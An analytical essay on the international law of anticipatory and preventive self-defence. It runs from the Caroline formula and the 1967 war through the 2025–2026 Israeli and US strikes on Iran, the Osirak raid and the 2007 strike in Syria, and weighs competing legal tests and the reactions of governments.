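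The crisis began on 11 May, when the Soviet Union started falsely telling Egypt that Israel had massed thirteen brigades near Syria, as Oren recounts in *Did Israel Want the Six Day War?*. Egyptian officers told their president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that there was no such danger, but he sent his army into Sinai anyway. He then ordered out the UN force stationed there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Estimates of the Egyptian troops in Sinai range from 50,000, in declassified CIA papers, to about 80,000. By June, defence treaties linked all of Israel's neighbours except Lebanon. In its decision to strike, the Israeli cabinet described the Arab armies as "deployed for a multi-front attack that threatens Israel's existence".

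That is strong evidence of capability and at least some evidence of preparation, but there is much less evidence that Nasser had decided to attack. Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet shortly before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian concentrations did "not prove that Nasser was really about to attack us", and added, "We decided to attack him." New Politics' *Looking Back June 1967 Middle East War*, which is critical of Israel, quotes the speech and reports that the head of the Mossad told the US defence secretary on 1 June that the two countries read the military intelligence in the same way. It concludes that Israeli officials did not expect an attack. Begin's remark deserves some caution, because in 1982 he was defending a war of choice in Lebanon and had a reason to present 1967 as another. Quigley (2013), in *Into the Intro*, also questions Israel's claim, using declassified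 government papers, and Kurtulus finds that the circumstances did not meet all the conditions for a pre-emptive war.

Oren replies to historians who think that Israel wanted the war. He argues that Israeli archives show a government desperate to avoid it. The foreign minister, Abba Eban, sought help from Washington, Moscow and the UN, and the prime minister at first refused to call up the reserves. This bears on necessity more than on imminence, since a government can try hard to avoid a war and still be wrong that an attack is coming. Oren also records that in mid-May the government's consensus was that Nasser wanted a public-relations victory rather than bloodshed, and that on 18 May the prime minister told the Americans he would not move unless Egypt closed the Straits. A blockade may be a serious wrong, but it differs from an air raid expected within days. Arab archives remain closed,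 so historians may never learn what Nasser had decided.

Even if an Egyptian attack was coming, 1967 is an awkward precedent for anticipatory self-defence, because Israel claimed that an attack had already begun. Eban told the United Nations that Egyptian forces had engaged Israel first on 5 June, by air and land, and had bombarded three villages. He invoked Article 51 on that basis, in a speech reproduced on the blog Kairosfocus (2007). Other governments therefore did not have to say whether they accepted a right to strike before an attack.

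### Whether the incident made law

The *Caroline* became famous largely because of scholars. Robert Jennings, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote in 1938 that the case had turned self-defence from a political excuse into a legal doctrine. Green doubts that it could have. States of the time claimed a much looser right of self-preservation. In 1807 Britain bombarded Copenhagen and attacked the Danish fleet, fearing what Napoleon might do from Denmark, and in 1817 the United States sent troops into Spanish Florida in the name of self-defence. Neither operation would have met Webster's standard. Letters between two governments also cannot bind all the others, and states did not adopt the formula soon afterwards. When Italy bombed and occupied Corfu in 1923 over the killing of an Italian, the international body handling the dispute called the occupation lawful and did not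 consider proportionality.

Critics also say Ashburton accepted the formula only to end a quarrel. Green gives this objection little weight, because governments always have political reasons for their legal positions, and customary law could not exist if those reasons disqualified the positions.

A more basic problem is that the Caroline raid, the standard authority for striking before an attack, may have taken place when an attack was already under way. Green argues that the raid was anticipatory because the rebels had yet to attack Canada. That is hard to reconcile with the British letters, which describe an armed force occupying British territory and firing on the inhabitants across the river. *The Merits of the Case*, by Forcese, quotes the English lawyer Robert Phillimore, who wrote in 1842 that the rebels had fired "day and night" upon the frontier. If these accounts are right, the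 raid was anticipatory only in part, in that the British also wanted to stop the rebels from growing stronger and crossing to the mainland.

None of this would matter much if states had later adopted the formula, as they can with a rule that began in a single incident. Green looks for evidence of this in state practice since 1945 and finds few explicit references. Ghana quoted the formula during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Israel cited the *Caroline* after rescuing hostages at Entebbe in 1976, and Iraq cited it in its war with Iran in 1980. The International Court of Justice has never mentioned the *Caroline* in its rulings on self-defence. But governments almost always say that defensive force must be necessary and proportionate, and the few that have claimed to act against a threat have generally called it imminent, as Pakistan did over Kashmir in 1948. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak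 reactor in 1981, several governments objected that no attack had been imminent. Green concludes that Webster's formula remains a surprisingly accurate guide to the law, though it is not itself the law.

This is persuasive for necessity and proportionality. The evidence on imminence is thinner, because a government can object that no attack was imminent without accepting that an imminent attack would have justified force. Many governments that condemned the Osirak raid rejected self-defence against any mere threat. The practice shows that states which claim a right to strike first accept imminence as a limit on it, but not that states in general accept the right.

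### Imminence as part of necessity

Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) that lawyers have given imminence too much weight. In his view, a border skirmish can be imminent without requiring force, while a more distant danger may require force now because the danger will soon be impossible to stop. He would treat imminence as one factor in judging necessity and set three conditions for using force: an adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack or something equivalent, alternatives have failed or are impracticable, and competent intelligence indicates that force is needed now.

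The wording of the formula gives Oakley some support. Webster applied "instant" to the necessity of self-defence, not to the attack, and did not use "imminent" in the formula. That word appears in an 1838 letter by Andrew Stevenson, the US minister in London, who wrote that the necessity must be "imminent and extreme". Green likewise treats closeness in time as part of necessity and proportionality rather than a separate rule. Asking whether force is needed now also leads people to examine the evidence on alternatives, which they can overlook when arguing about dates.

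The disagreement is over whether strong evidence on the other factors can make up for an attack being far off. Oakley thinks it can, and that a state building highly destructive weapons may begin to satisfy his first condition if it has the intent and ability to use them. This moves towards the last-chance standard, under which an attack can count as imminent if waiting would lose the last effective chance to defend against it. That standard is a possible rule, but it is hard to attribute to Webster, who wanted proof that the raiders could not have waited until daylight.

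## Force at the last chance to defend, and the strikes on Iran

A state that follows the *Caroline* test has to wait until an attack is close, and by then it may be too late to stop it. In the example of the half-finished warheads, the neighbour would gain a right to strike only after the weapons were in their bunkers. The last-chance standard could allow it to strike before then.

### Schmitt's three conditions

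Michael Schmitt, who teaches international law at West Point and the University of Reading, proposed a well-known version of the standard in 2003. The year before, the US government had argued that terrorists and hostile states could attack with weapons of mass destruction without warning. Schmitt restates his test in Articles of War's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under this test, a state may strike first if its adversary is able to attack and has "irrevocably committed itself to attack", and if the state must act now or lose the ability to defend itself effectively. A strike that fails any of these three conditions is preventive, and Schmitt considers it unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it.

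If the neighbour learns that the enemy cabinet has ordered an attack for the day the warheads are ready, the *Caroline* test rules out a strike because the attack is still months away. Schmitt's test probably allows one, if a capability a few months off is close enough. But if the cabinet has ordered only the warheads, and may want them as a deterrent, the same strike is preventive. The bunkers do not change that, because a last chance to strike matters only if there is an attack to stop.

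Eric Holder, then US attorney general, used similar reasoning in 2012 to explain when an individual poses an imminent threat. He said officials should consider "the relevant window of opportunity to act", and the president did not have to wait until the time and place of an attack were clear.

Schmitt concedes in Articles of War's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (2025) that the test is a reinterpretation of the law, and he cites the legal scholar Thomas Franck's finding that the negotiators of the UN Charter deliberately excluded anticipatory self-defence. He argues that states may reread a vague rule when circumstances change in ways its drafters did not foresee. Some governments already do this when they treat a cyber operation with nationwide economic effects as an armed attack. The new reading must be in good faith, serve the rule's purpose and not be absurd. Schmitt accepts that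 states cannot make new rules this way, but his critics can reply that changing when force becomes lawful does make a new rule. If they are right, the test needs the general acceptance that Nolte and Randelzhofer require for any new reading of Article 51.

### Bethlehem's five factors

Daniel Bethlehem, a former principal legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a looser version of the standard in 2012. One of his sixteen principles lists five factors for judging whether an attack is imminent:

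- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the harm it would probably do if nobody stopped it
- whether the defender will have another opportunity to act effectively with less harm to others

A government does not need to know where an attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one. Schmitt requires all three of his conditions to be met, whereas a government using Bethlehem's list could decide that a weapon's destructiveness makes up for doubt about whether the enemy will use it.

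Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, endorsed these factors in a speech in January 2017. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton, Just Security, 2026) names Britain, Australia and Israel as states that have advanced the last-chance reading. British governments have limited this reading. Lord Goldsmith, an earlier attorney general, told Parliament in 2004 that the law does not allow a strike against a threat "more remote" than an imminent attack.

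Bethlehem wrote his principles for self-defence against terrorist groups. These groups may have no government to negotiate with and no cities to threaten in return, and their members may disappear after being found once. A state building a weapon over several years is easier to watch, bargain with and deter. Anyone applying Bethlehem's factors to a state's weapons programme therefore has to explain why those alternatives to force would fail.

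O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, calls this approach "contextual imminence" and argues that it restates the old requirement of necessity. On O'Meara's account, a government that considers gravity, probability and remaining opportunities is asking whether force is the only reasonable way to stop a future attack. O'Meara doubts that contextual imminence is yet part of customary law, but thinks it would still limit when states could strike. A state would have to identify a particular future attack, and could not use force against a latent threat, however grave.

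That last requirement is essential. Necessity concerns what it would take to avert an attack, and it presupposes that there is an attack to avert. If the gravity of the threatened attack and the closing window for stopping it also help to prove that the attack is coming, they can replace evidence that anyone has decided to attack.

### Israel's strikes in June 2025

The United States and Iran began talks on Iran's nuclear programme in April 2025, with Oman mediating, and President Trump gave Iran 60 days to make a deal. On 12 June the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its obligations. The agency could not verify that Iran had kept all its nuclear material out of weapons. Israel attacked the next day, two days before the sixth round of talks. It bombed nuclear sites, missile forces and air defences, and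 killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, including at its cities. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that if Israel did not act now, "there will not be another generation". Israel's ambassador to the UN said that Iran was planning a new attack on several fronts, and according to media reports, Israeli intelligence claimed that Iran was preparing to test the assembly of a weapon. Orakhelashvili (2025), in *Legal debate on the conflict between Israel and Iran*, calls Israel's letter to the Security Council rather sparse on legal detail. The letter described the operation as the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". The window in Schmitt's test is different because it is the last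 chance to stop an attack, and a state may acquire a weapon years before using it, or never use it.

Schmitt applied his three conditions to the strikes three days after they began. On capability, nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had said in March that Iran was not building one, though she said its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Schmitt thought it reasonable to count a capability that Iran would probably soon acquire, especially because Iran could hide a finished weapon underground.

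Schmitt based his view of Iran's intent on decades of threats, including a statement by its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in May 2025 that Israel "should certainly be eradicated". He argued that the side making the threats should bear the risk that others take them too seriously. He also argued that a state has more leeway when its survival is at stake, and cited the International Court of Justice, which declined in 1996 to rule out the defensive use of nuclear weapons in such an extreme case. But the Court was considering which weapons a state may use in self-defence, not how early it may strike.

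The evidence was mixed on whether this was Israel's last opportunity to defend itself. Israel's ambassador in Washington said that Iran had no intention of giving up its programme, and Iran had answered the IAEA by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location". But the United States still planned to negotiate on 15 June, though that plan may have been a ruse, and the IAEA's finding was due to go to the Security Council. Schmitt concluded that lawyers could make a respectable case either way, though the case for Israel required "a somewhat liberal interpretation" of every condition.

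Schmitt's 2025 analysis is generous to Israel, especially on intent. He asked whether it was "not unreasonable" for Israel to expect an attack, whereas in 2003 he had required one that was "almost certainly going to occur". A Völkerrechtsblog post applied the same test to the same facts and found no concrete evidence that Iran's leaders were committed to a nuclear attack, and no public evidence that Israel had reached its last chance to defend itself. Middle East Eye reported that Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at Reading, judged the operation "almost certainly illegal" on the facts then known.

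Some of the reasons for striking in June also had more to do with it being a good opportunity than with it being the last one. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences the previous October, and Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally in Lebanon, was too weak to retaliate in force. Israel's defence minister said Iran was "more exposed than ever" to strikes on its nuclear facilities. A favourable moment can become a last chance if the enemy is about to repair its defences and move its weapons out of reach. But the defender must still show that an attack would follow, and Israel did not show this.

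### The argument that the war had already begun

Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, offered a different defence of the June strikes in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (Just Security, 2025). They agreed that a state has no right to use force against a distant threat, but argued that Israel had escalated a war Iran was already fighting against it. Armed groups backed by Iran had been attacking Israel for 20 months, Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, and its leaders kept threatening to do so again. Cohen and Shany considered it artificial to treat each exchange of fire as a separate conflict.

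This argument starts from attacks that have taken place, so even a government that takes the strict view of Article 51 could consider it. Cohen and Shany held that the requirements of necessity and proportionality apply throughout the war. But they thought that a state already defending itself need not wait for its enemy's next escalation to become imminent, since armies fighting defensive wars launch surprise offensives. Israel also had reason to reassess the danger if Iran was close to a nuclear bomb.

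Milanovic objected that Israeli leaders had described the operation's purpose as stopping a future nuclear attack, so he saw no reason to judge it as a response to something else. He also argued that occasional missiles from Hezbollah or the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, could not make it necessary and proportionate to bomb nuclear facilities and kill Iran's military leadership. Cohen and Shany answered that Israel had spoken of a "seven-front war" since 2023 and had already referred to "ongoing" Iranian hostilities in its letters after the 2024 missile attacks. They admitted that proportionality was the harder question.

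It is also hard to say who attacked first. Brian Finucane, a former US government lawyer, points out in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) that both Iranian barrages of 2024 followed Israeli attacks. Israel had killed Iranian officials in a government building in Damascus before the April barrage, and a Hamas leader in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon before the October one. Iran's support for the armed groups gives Israel a right of self-defence against Iran only if it amounts to substantial involvement in their attacks, and supplying weapons is not enough.

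Schmitt had no doubt that Israel and Iran were already at war before 13 June. He still thought Israel needed a new justification, because it had turned to nuclear targets after a relative lull. His position is close to Greenwood's view that self-defence restricts any significant widening of a war, and it seems right here. The ongoing conflict could help to justify strikes on Iran's missiles, because Iran had already fired some and was threatening to fire more. It does much less to justify strikes on a nuclear programme that had played no part in the fighting.

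The United States used both lines of argument. In the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), it told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel. It called Israel's strikes "the latest stage" of an international armed conflict, but gave its own objective as destroying Iran's enrichment capacity so that Iran could not obtain and use a nuclear weapon. It argued that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith and that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume Iran would not use a nuclear device, but it did not call an attack imminent. If that argument were enough, a state could use force without showing that its enemy had decided to attack, as long as the enemy could not be trusted not to.

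### Claims of imminence in 2026

In January 2026 Iran's government killed thousands of protesters, and President Trump threatened to intervene on their behalf. He then shifted his demands to Iran's nuclear programme. Talks resumed in February, and on the 19th Trump set a deadline of 10 to 15 days. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing Khamenei and several other leaders. Middle East Eye reported that hours earlier Oman's foreign minister had said Iran had agreed never to hold material that could make a bomb. The mediators had expected technical discussions to continue the following week.

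Schmitt reached a much firmer conclusion about this war than about the 2025 strikes. Shortly before it began, he, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman argued in Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026) that neither the United States nor Israel had an arguable claim of anticipatory self-defence. The June strikes had badly damaged Iran's programme, which Trump said they had "decimated", and talks were under way. Israel and the United States had shown that they could strike Iran again almost at will, which made it hard to argue that this was their last opportunity. Even if the talks failed, a strike could be lawful only if Iran had both a weapons capability and a clear intent to use it. Milanovic, whom Middle East Eye also quotes, found no imminent attack "even on the broadest possible understanding of imminence".

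The difference between Schmitt's two verdicts suggests that his test does constrain states, at least when a lawyer applies it before the bombing. The same hostile government was in power in Tehran both times, and its rhetoric had not softened. But the time it would need to build a weapon had changed, and so had the number of chances its enemies would get to stop it.

US officials nevertheless said that the threat was imminent, but described it differently. Trump said that the Iranians "were going to attack first". A White House statement quoted by JNS, a Jewish news agency, referred to an "imminent nuclear threat". Yet the administration's 2 March report to Congress did not mention an imminent attack, and the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned that month, writing that Iran had posed "no imminent threat to our nation".

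Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave the most unusual account on 2 March. He said Washington knew Israel was about to attack Iran and believed Iran would respond by attacking American forces, so the United States struck first to reduce its losses. Eliav Lieblich examines this reasoning in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026). A government that acts on it has to predict both that its friend will attack and that the enemy will then retaliate against that government's forces. Either prediction could be wrong, or somebody could persuade one of the parties to hold back.

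Lieblich accepts that such a claim could work in theory for a bystander. Suppose Boris has threatened to shoot Clara, who has wronged nobody, if Anna attacks him, and Anna is about to attack. If Anna's attack would be lawful and Clara has reliable information that it is coming, Clara might be entitled to stop Boris first. If Anna's attack would be unlawful, it is less clear whether Clara should act against Boris or Anna. But if Clara is helping Anna, she has no such claim, because she can remove the danger by withdrawing her help or talking Anna out of the attack.

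The United States was in the position of the helper. It had planned the operation with Israel for months, supplied the intelligence that led to Khamenei, and is by far Israel's largest arms supplier. Rubio later backed away from the claim. If other governments had accepted it, any two allies could have created an imminent threat for themselves by agreeing that one of them would attack.

### The State Department's case

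The United States gave the Security Council its formal account in the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). Besides claiming that a conflict was already under way and that it was defending Israel, it wrote that Iran had greatly expanded its production of ballistic missiles since June 2025 to shield the rebuilding of its nuclear programme. It also argued that any judgement of imminence had to take account of decades of Iranian conduct, going back to the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran.

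Finucane replied that past wrongs do not create a permanent right to use force. Whatever right of self-defence the 1979 hostage crisis gave the United States ended long ago, after Iran freed the hostages under an agreement between the two governments. The United States did not rely on the crisis to justify force even when it fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988.

The State Department posted a fuller defence of the strikes on its website on 21 April. In the text reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library, the department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He relied instead on the ongoing conflict, which he argued had not ended in June 2025 because the parties had kept preparing to fight and no one had declared the hostilities over.

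Finucane points out that Trump announced the "Official END" of the 12-day war in June 2025, and that in October the State Department counted the war between Israel and Iran among eight that the president had ended. The claim that nobody had declared an end to the war is therefore wrong. Finucane also objects that Rubinstein never says exactly when the conflict began. Without a starting date, nobody can tell whether Iran or its opponents attacked first, which matters because a state that started a war unlawfully cannot make it lawful by continuing it.

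Rubinstein's main legal authority is a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors. Egan said that once a state has lawfully used force against an armed group, it need not show before each later action that another attack is imminent. Rubinstein applies this to a war against a state, and extends it to necessity and proportionality, which Egan did not mention in that passage. Finucane cites a 2016 US government policy framework under which necessity and proportionality still limit self-defence during an armed conflict when force could affect other states' rights. He adds that capturing a single soldier can begin an international armed conflict, so on Rubinstein's reasoning such a capture could free a government from having to justify a full-scale war.

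JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes US-Israeli security cooperation, defends the theory by arguing that the American right of self-defence lasts until Iran loses its willingness or capacity to attack. It says that treating Iran's attacks as separate events is illogical because Iran is only waiting for good moments to strike. That worry is reasonable when an enemy pauses only to rearm, but hostile states nearly always keep some capacity to attack, so this right might never expire.

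Rubinstein also argues that the war would satisfy the tests of necessity and proportionality if they did apply. A defender may consider the whole series of past attacks and use the force needed to deter future ones. He points to well over 100 attacks by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and allied groups on US personnel in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024, and to several failed attempts at negotiation. Finucane answers that Rubinstein names no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States since June 2025, and that the February talks had not failed. He also blames Trump for leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran had accepted tight limits and international inspection. This criticism seems less important, since a government may have to deal with a danger that its own bad policy made worse. The strongest evidence against necessity is that the mediators expected talks to continue the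 following week.

Rubinstein says his argument does not rely on imminence, but he argues for a very early version of the last-chance standard. Citing Bethlehem, he says officials should consider the power of nuclear weapons, the conduct of the state concerned and the likelihood of later opportunities to act. In a footnote, he argues that a state need not wait until a "self-avowedly hostile actor" has a nuclear missile ready to launch. He says the last effective opportunity to protect civilians from such a government would come "before it obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it".

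Rubinstein is probably right about the practical problem, since nobody may dare to bomb a hostile state once it has nuclear missiles. But his version omits two of Schmitt's three conditions. The enemy need not yet be able to attack, and declared hostility replaces a commitment to do so. The only remaining condition is that the window for effective defence is closing. For any nuclear programme, that window closes when the first weapon is finished, so every such programme in the hands of a "rogue regime" would become a lawful target during its construction. This would remove Goldsmith's limit and most of the difference between the last-chance standard and a right to destroy a growing capability.

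The legal argument continued after a ceasefire halted the fighting on 8 April. That month, more than 100 experts signed a letter, published by Just Security (2026), concluding that the strikes had clearly violated the UN Charter. Geoffrey Corn and three colleagues published a response three days later, according to Just Security's dated list of such articles. By June, Bridgeman was writing in Just Security about a memorandum of understanding with Iran. A binding ruling on the war is unlikely, given the US veto and the limits of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction.

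### How other governments reacted

Governments were less critical of the 2026 war than legal scholars were. Shany and Cohen survey the first week of reactions in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026):

| Position | States and organisations |
|---|---|
| Outright support | Canada, Australia, Ukraine, Albania, the NATO secretary general |
| Support for the aims, no judgement on legality | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand |
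| Breach of the rules, but with justification | Belgium |
| Criticism of the operation's legality | Spain, Italy, France |
| Condemnation of the US-Israeli operation | China, Russia |
| Condemnation of both sides | African Union |

Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies" and that a legal classification would have little effect. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the way the operation was carried out did not comply with the norms, but called the operation justified for global security. Britain at first restricted the use of its bases. On 11 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution condemned Iran's strikes on the Gulf states and Jordan but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. An opinion article published by JNS (2026) concludes from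 this that the American and Israeli strikes were lawful defence.

Shany and Cohen find the 2026 operation hard to justify, because the June strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme and ceasefires had sharply reduced the fighting. They offer two explanations for the mild reactions. Governments may have regarded the war as illegal but legitimate, as many regarded NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. Or they may be returning to an older right of self-preservation, under which no rule can stop a state from protecting its existence. Both ideas trouble Shany and Cohen, who see an obvious danger of abuse. But they argue that Israel faced an enemy committed to destroying it and a Security Council that would not act, and that lawyers who offer no workable answer will lose influence.

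Dannenbaum and Hamilton dispute the premise. States can create a new customary rule by breaking an old one, but only if they propose a rule that would apply to everyone. Dannenbaum and Hamilton argue that the United States and Israel proposed no such rule and sought no approval from the Security Council, the General Assembly or any regional body. Governments that stayed quiet may have feared Trump or welcomed the result, and would hardly accept the same right for a state that felt threatened by them. Rubinstein's footnote, published six weeks later, partly states a general rule, but he does not say who decides which regimes are rogue.

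These reactions suggest that the war has done little to establish the last-chance standard as customary law. Political support for a war's aims is evidence of a legal rule only when governments say that the law permits what they support. Merz declined to give a legal opinion, and Belgium's foreign minister conceded a breach. The Security Council's silence proves little because one of the attackers holds a veto. Even the United States, which had every reason to invoke a broad reading of imminence, based its case on a war that it said had never ended.

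## Force against a growing capability, from Osirak to the Bush doctrine

Supporters of preventive force drop the most restrictive condition in Schmitt's test. They would let a state destroy a grave enough capability while an enemy is still building it, without evidence that anyone has decided to attack. Israel defended a position of this kind in 1981, after bombing a reactor in Iraq, and the United States included a version of it in its 2002 national security strategy.

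### The case for not waiting

A government preparing a nuclear or biological attack may not be detected the way an army preparing to invade usually is, because a few people can hide the weapon and deliver it without any movement that a satellite could see. A rule that makes the victim wait for a reliable sign of an attack does not protect the victim if the first such sign is the attack itself.

The usual alternative to preventive force is deterrence, which worked against the Soviet Union. Supporters of preventive force reply that deterrence depends on who is in power. A reckless ruler may risk his people's lives, or pass a weapon to a group that has no territory to retaliate against. He may also benefit from a bomb he never uses. If Iraq had possessed nuclear weapons when it seized Kuwait in 1990, other states might not have dared to drive it out.

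Governments also have a practical reason to strike early. A reactor that has never run can be bombed like any other building, but once a reactor has operated, its fuel is highly radioactive, and a raid could scatter it over the nearest city. A government that waits for better evidence may then have to choose between killing thousands of people and doing nothing.

The argument for a preventive strike based on expected deaths relies on a guessed probability and ignores whatever the strike might provoke. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a hostile regime will one day use a bomb that would kill 500,000 people, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, compared with perhaps a dozen deaths in a well-timed raid. The same reasoning would favour bombing in almost any case where a state's enemy had a nuclear programme.

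### The raid on Osirak

On the evening of 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad and destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished research reactor supplied by France. Fourteen American-built planes had flown low over Jordan and Saudi Arabia to reach it, according to the chairman's opening statement in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). Ireland's delegate told the UN Security Council that the bombs had killed Iraqis and a French technician, but acknowledged that Israel had tried to limit casualties.

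Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, gave his government's reasons five days later, at the meeting recorded in the UN Security Council's *S/PV.2280* (1981). Iraq had fought Israel in 1948, 1967 and 1973 and had refused even to sign an armistice. In 1980 its president, Saddam Hussein, proclaimed a charter that renounced the use of force except against Israel, which it called a "deformed entity". Iraq had plenty of oil and no nuclear power programme, yet it had insisted on weapons-grade fuel, enriched to 93 per cent, when France offered a safer kind. It had also bought a laboratory that could extract plutonium. Blum said that Iraq could have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s, and that years of Israeli appeals to Iraq's European suppliers had achieved nothing.

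He explained the timing by saying that Osirak would start up within weeks, and that bombing it afterwards would have covered Baghdad in fallout. Israel had attacked late on a Sunday, when it expected the workers to have gone home, and had spared two smaller reactors because they were already running.

Israel's deadline was therefore the last date for bombing the reactor safely. Israel itself estimated that Iraq was still years away from a weapon. The deadline was a humane reason to bomb in June instead of October if a raid was going to happen anyway, but it does not show that a raid was necessary. France could still have withheld the remaining fuel or insisted on the safer kind, although Blum argued that Iraq could have made plutonium even with the safer fuel.

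Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, gave a different picture of the programme at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). He said his inspectors had last visited in January and accounted for all the nuclear material. To make enough plutonium for weapons, Iraq would have had to surround the reactor core with a uranium blanket large enough for an inspector to see. Blum replied that inspectors came only three or four times a year, usually gave notice and could examine only what Iraq declared. Iraq had also kept them away in November 1980, early in its war with Iran. Blum also quoted an unnamed IAEA source who had told *The New York Times* that many at the agency thought Iraq probably intended to build nuclear weapons one day.

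Eklund and Blum could both have been right, because Iraq may not have broken any rules yet but intended to break one later. A government considering a preventive strike will often face similar evidence.

Blum's legal argument was bolder than the one Israel made in 2025. He called it absurd to apply the *Caroline* test to a nuclear threat, since the incident long predated Hiroshima. He also quoted his leading authority, Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice, who had written in 1952 that it would be a "travesty" to make a state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. Iraq's delegate then read out the whole passage, in which Waldock said that a threatened state must first go to the United Nations and could act only if the UN failed and an attack became "manifestly imminent". In a sentence that Blum had left out, Waldock added that the attack must be imminent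 "within the strict doctrine of the *Caroline*", the test that Blum was asking the Council to abandon.

After the raid, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, declared that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that the precedent would bind future Israeli governments. This policy became known as the Begin doctrine. Begin was describing what Israel would do, and did not suggest that its enemies had the same right.

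### What the Security Council condemned

On 19 June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487 (1981), which "strongly condemns" the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It called on Israel to refrain from any such attack or threat in future and to open its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Iraq had wanted sanctions and blamed the American veto for their absence. The resolution did not use the word "aggression", which the General Assembly's Resolution 36/27 applied to the raid later that year.

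The UN Security Council did not explain why Israel's claim of self-defence had failed, and its members rejected the claim for different reasons. Mexico's delegate said that a state could not plead self-defence where no armed attack had taken place, and that the old doctrine of preventive war had served powerful states by letting them decide what counted as a threat. Uganda's delegate made the same argument and dismissed Israel's evidence as "speculative conjecture". Seventeen years later, Uganda's army listed preventing future attacks among its aims in Congo.

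The US ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave a much narrower reason, that Israel had violated the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. Taken alone, that would suggest that a state could lawfully bomb a reactor once diplomacy had failed. But Brian Finucane, in Just Security, quotes a broader statement of the US position in 1981, which was that there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that having the arms to harm or even wipe out a neighbour is not "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". This rejects the preventive view outright, and it is especially good evidence of the law because it came from Israel's closest ally.

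The American political response was more forgiving. President Reagan said that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". His government suspended delivery of four F-16 fighters, but the acting secretary of state, Walter Stoessel, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it had not decided whether Israel had broken the terms on which it received American weapons. He called the issue "political rather than legal". Governments can sympathise with a state that breaks the law, and the United States still voted for the condemnation.

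Some lawyers defended the raid without relying on a right of preventive self-defence. *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*, a comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, argues that it harmed neither Iraq's territorial integrity nor its political independence, which Article 2(4) protects. If that were enough, a state could bomb almost any target abroad as long as its forces then withdrew. Article 2(4) also forbids any other force inconsistent with the UN's purposes.

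The Christian Science Monitor's *A legal defense of the Israeli raid* argues that because Iraq itself claimed to be at war with Israel, Israel could bomb any installation that might help Iraq's war effort, without having to prove that the reactor was producing bombs. The United States made a similar argument about Iran in 2026. The argument was weak in 1981, when Israel and Iraq had not fought a war against each other for almost eight years. Mexico's delegate answered that a supposed state of war does not suspend the ban on force.

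The vote on Osirak is the best single piece of evidence against a right of preventive self-defence. Israel stated its claim openly, more than 50 speakers took part in the debate, and no member of the Council accepted the claim. The vote is weaker evidence against a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, because a government that accepted that right could still have voted for the resolution.

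### The strike on Syria in 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern Syrian desert. The US government said the following April that the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help and close to completion. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor, which Syria should have declared. Few governments protested against the raid, and the Security Council did not condemn it.

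Israel did not publicly admit to the strike until March 2018 and sent no Article 51 letter, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that opinion had changed since 1981, though supporters of the Begin doctrine can read it that way. Syria complained that Israeli planes had violated its airspace and dropped munitions, but it denied having a reactor and soon cleared the site. That denial made it hard for Syria to ask the Council to condemn the reactor's destruction.

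The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, did criticise Israel for bombing the site before his inspectors could examine it, and the United States for withholding its information until months afterwards.

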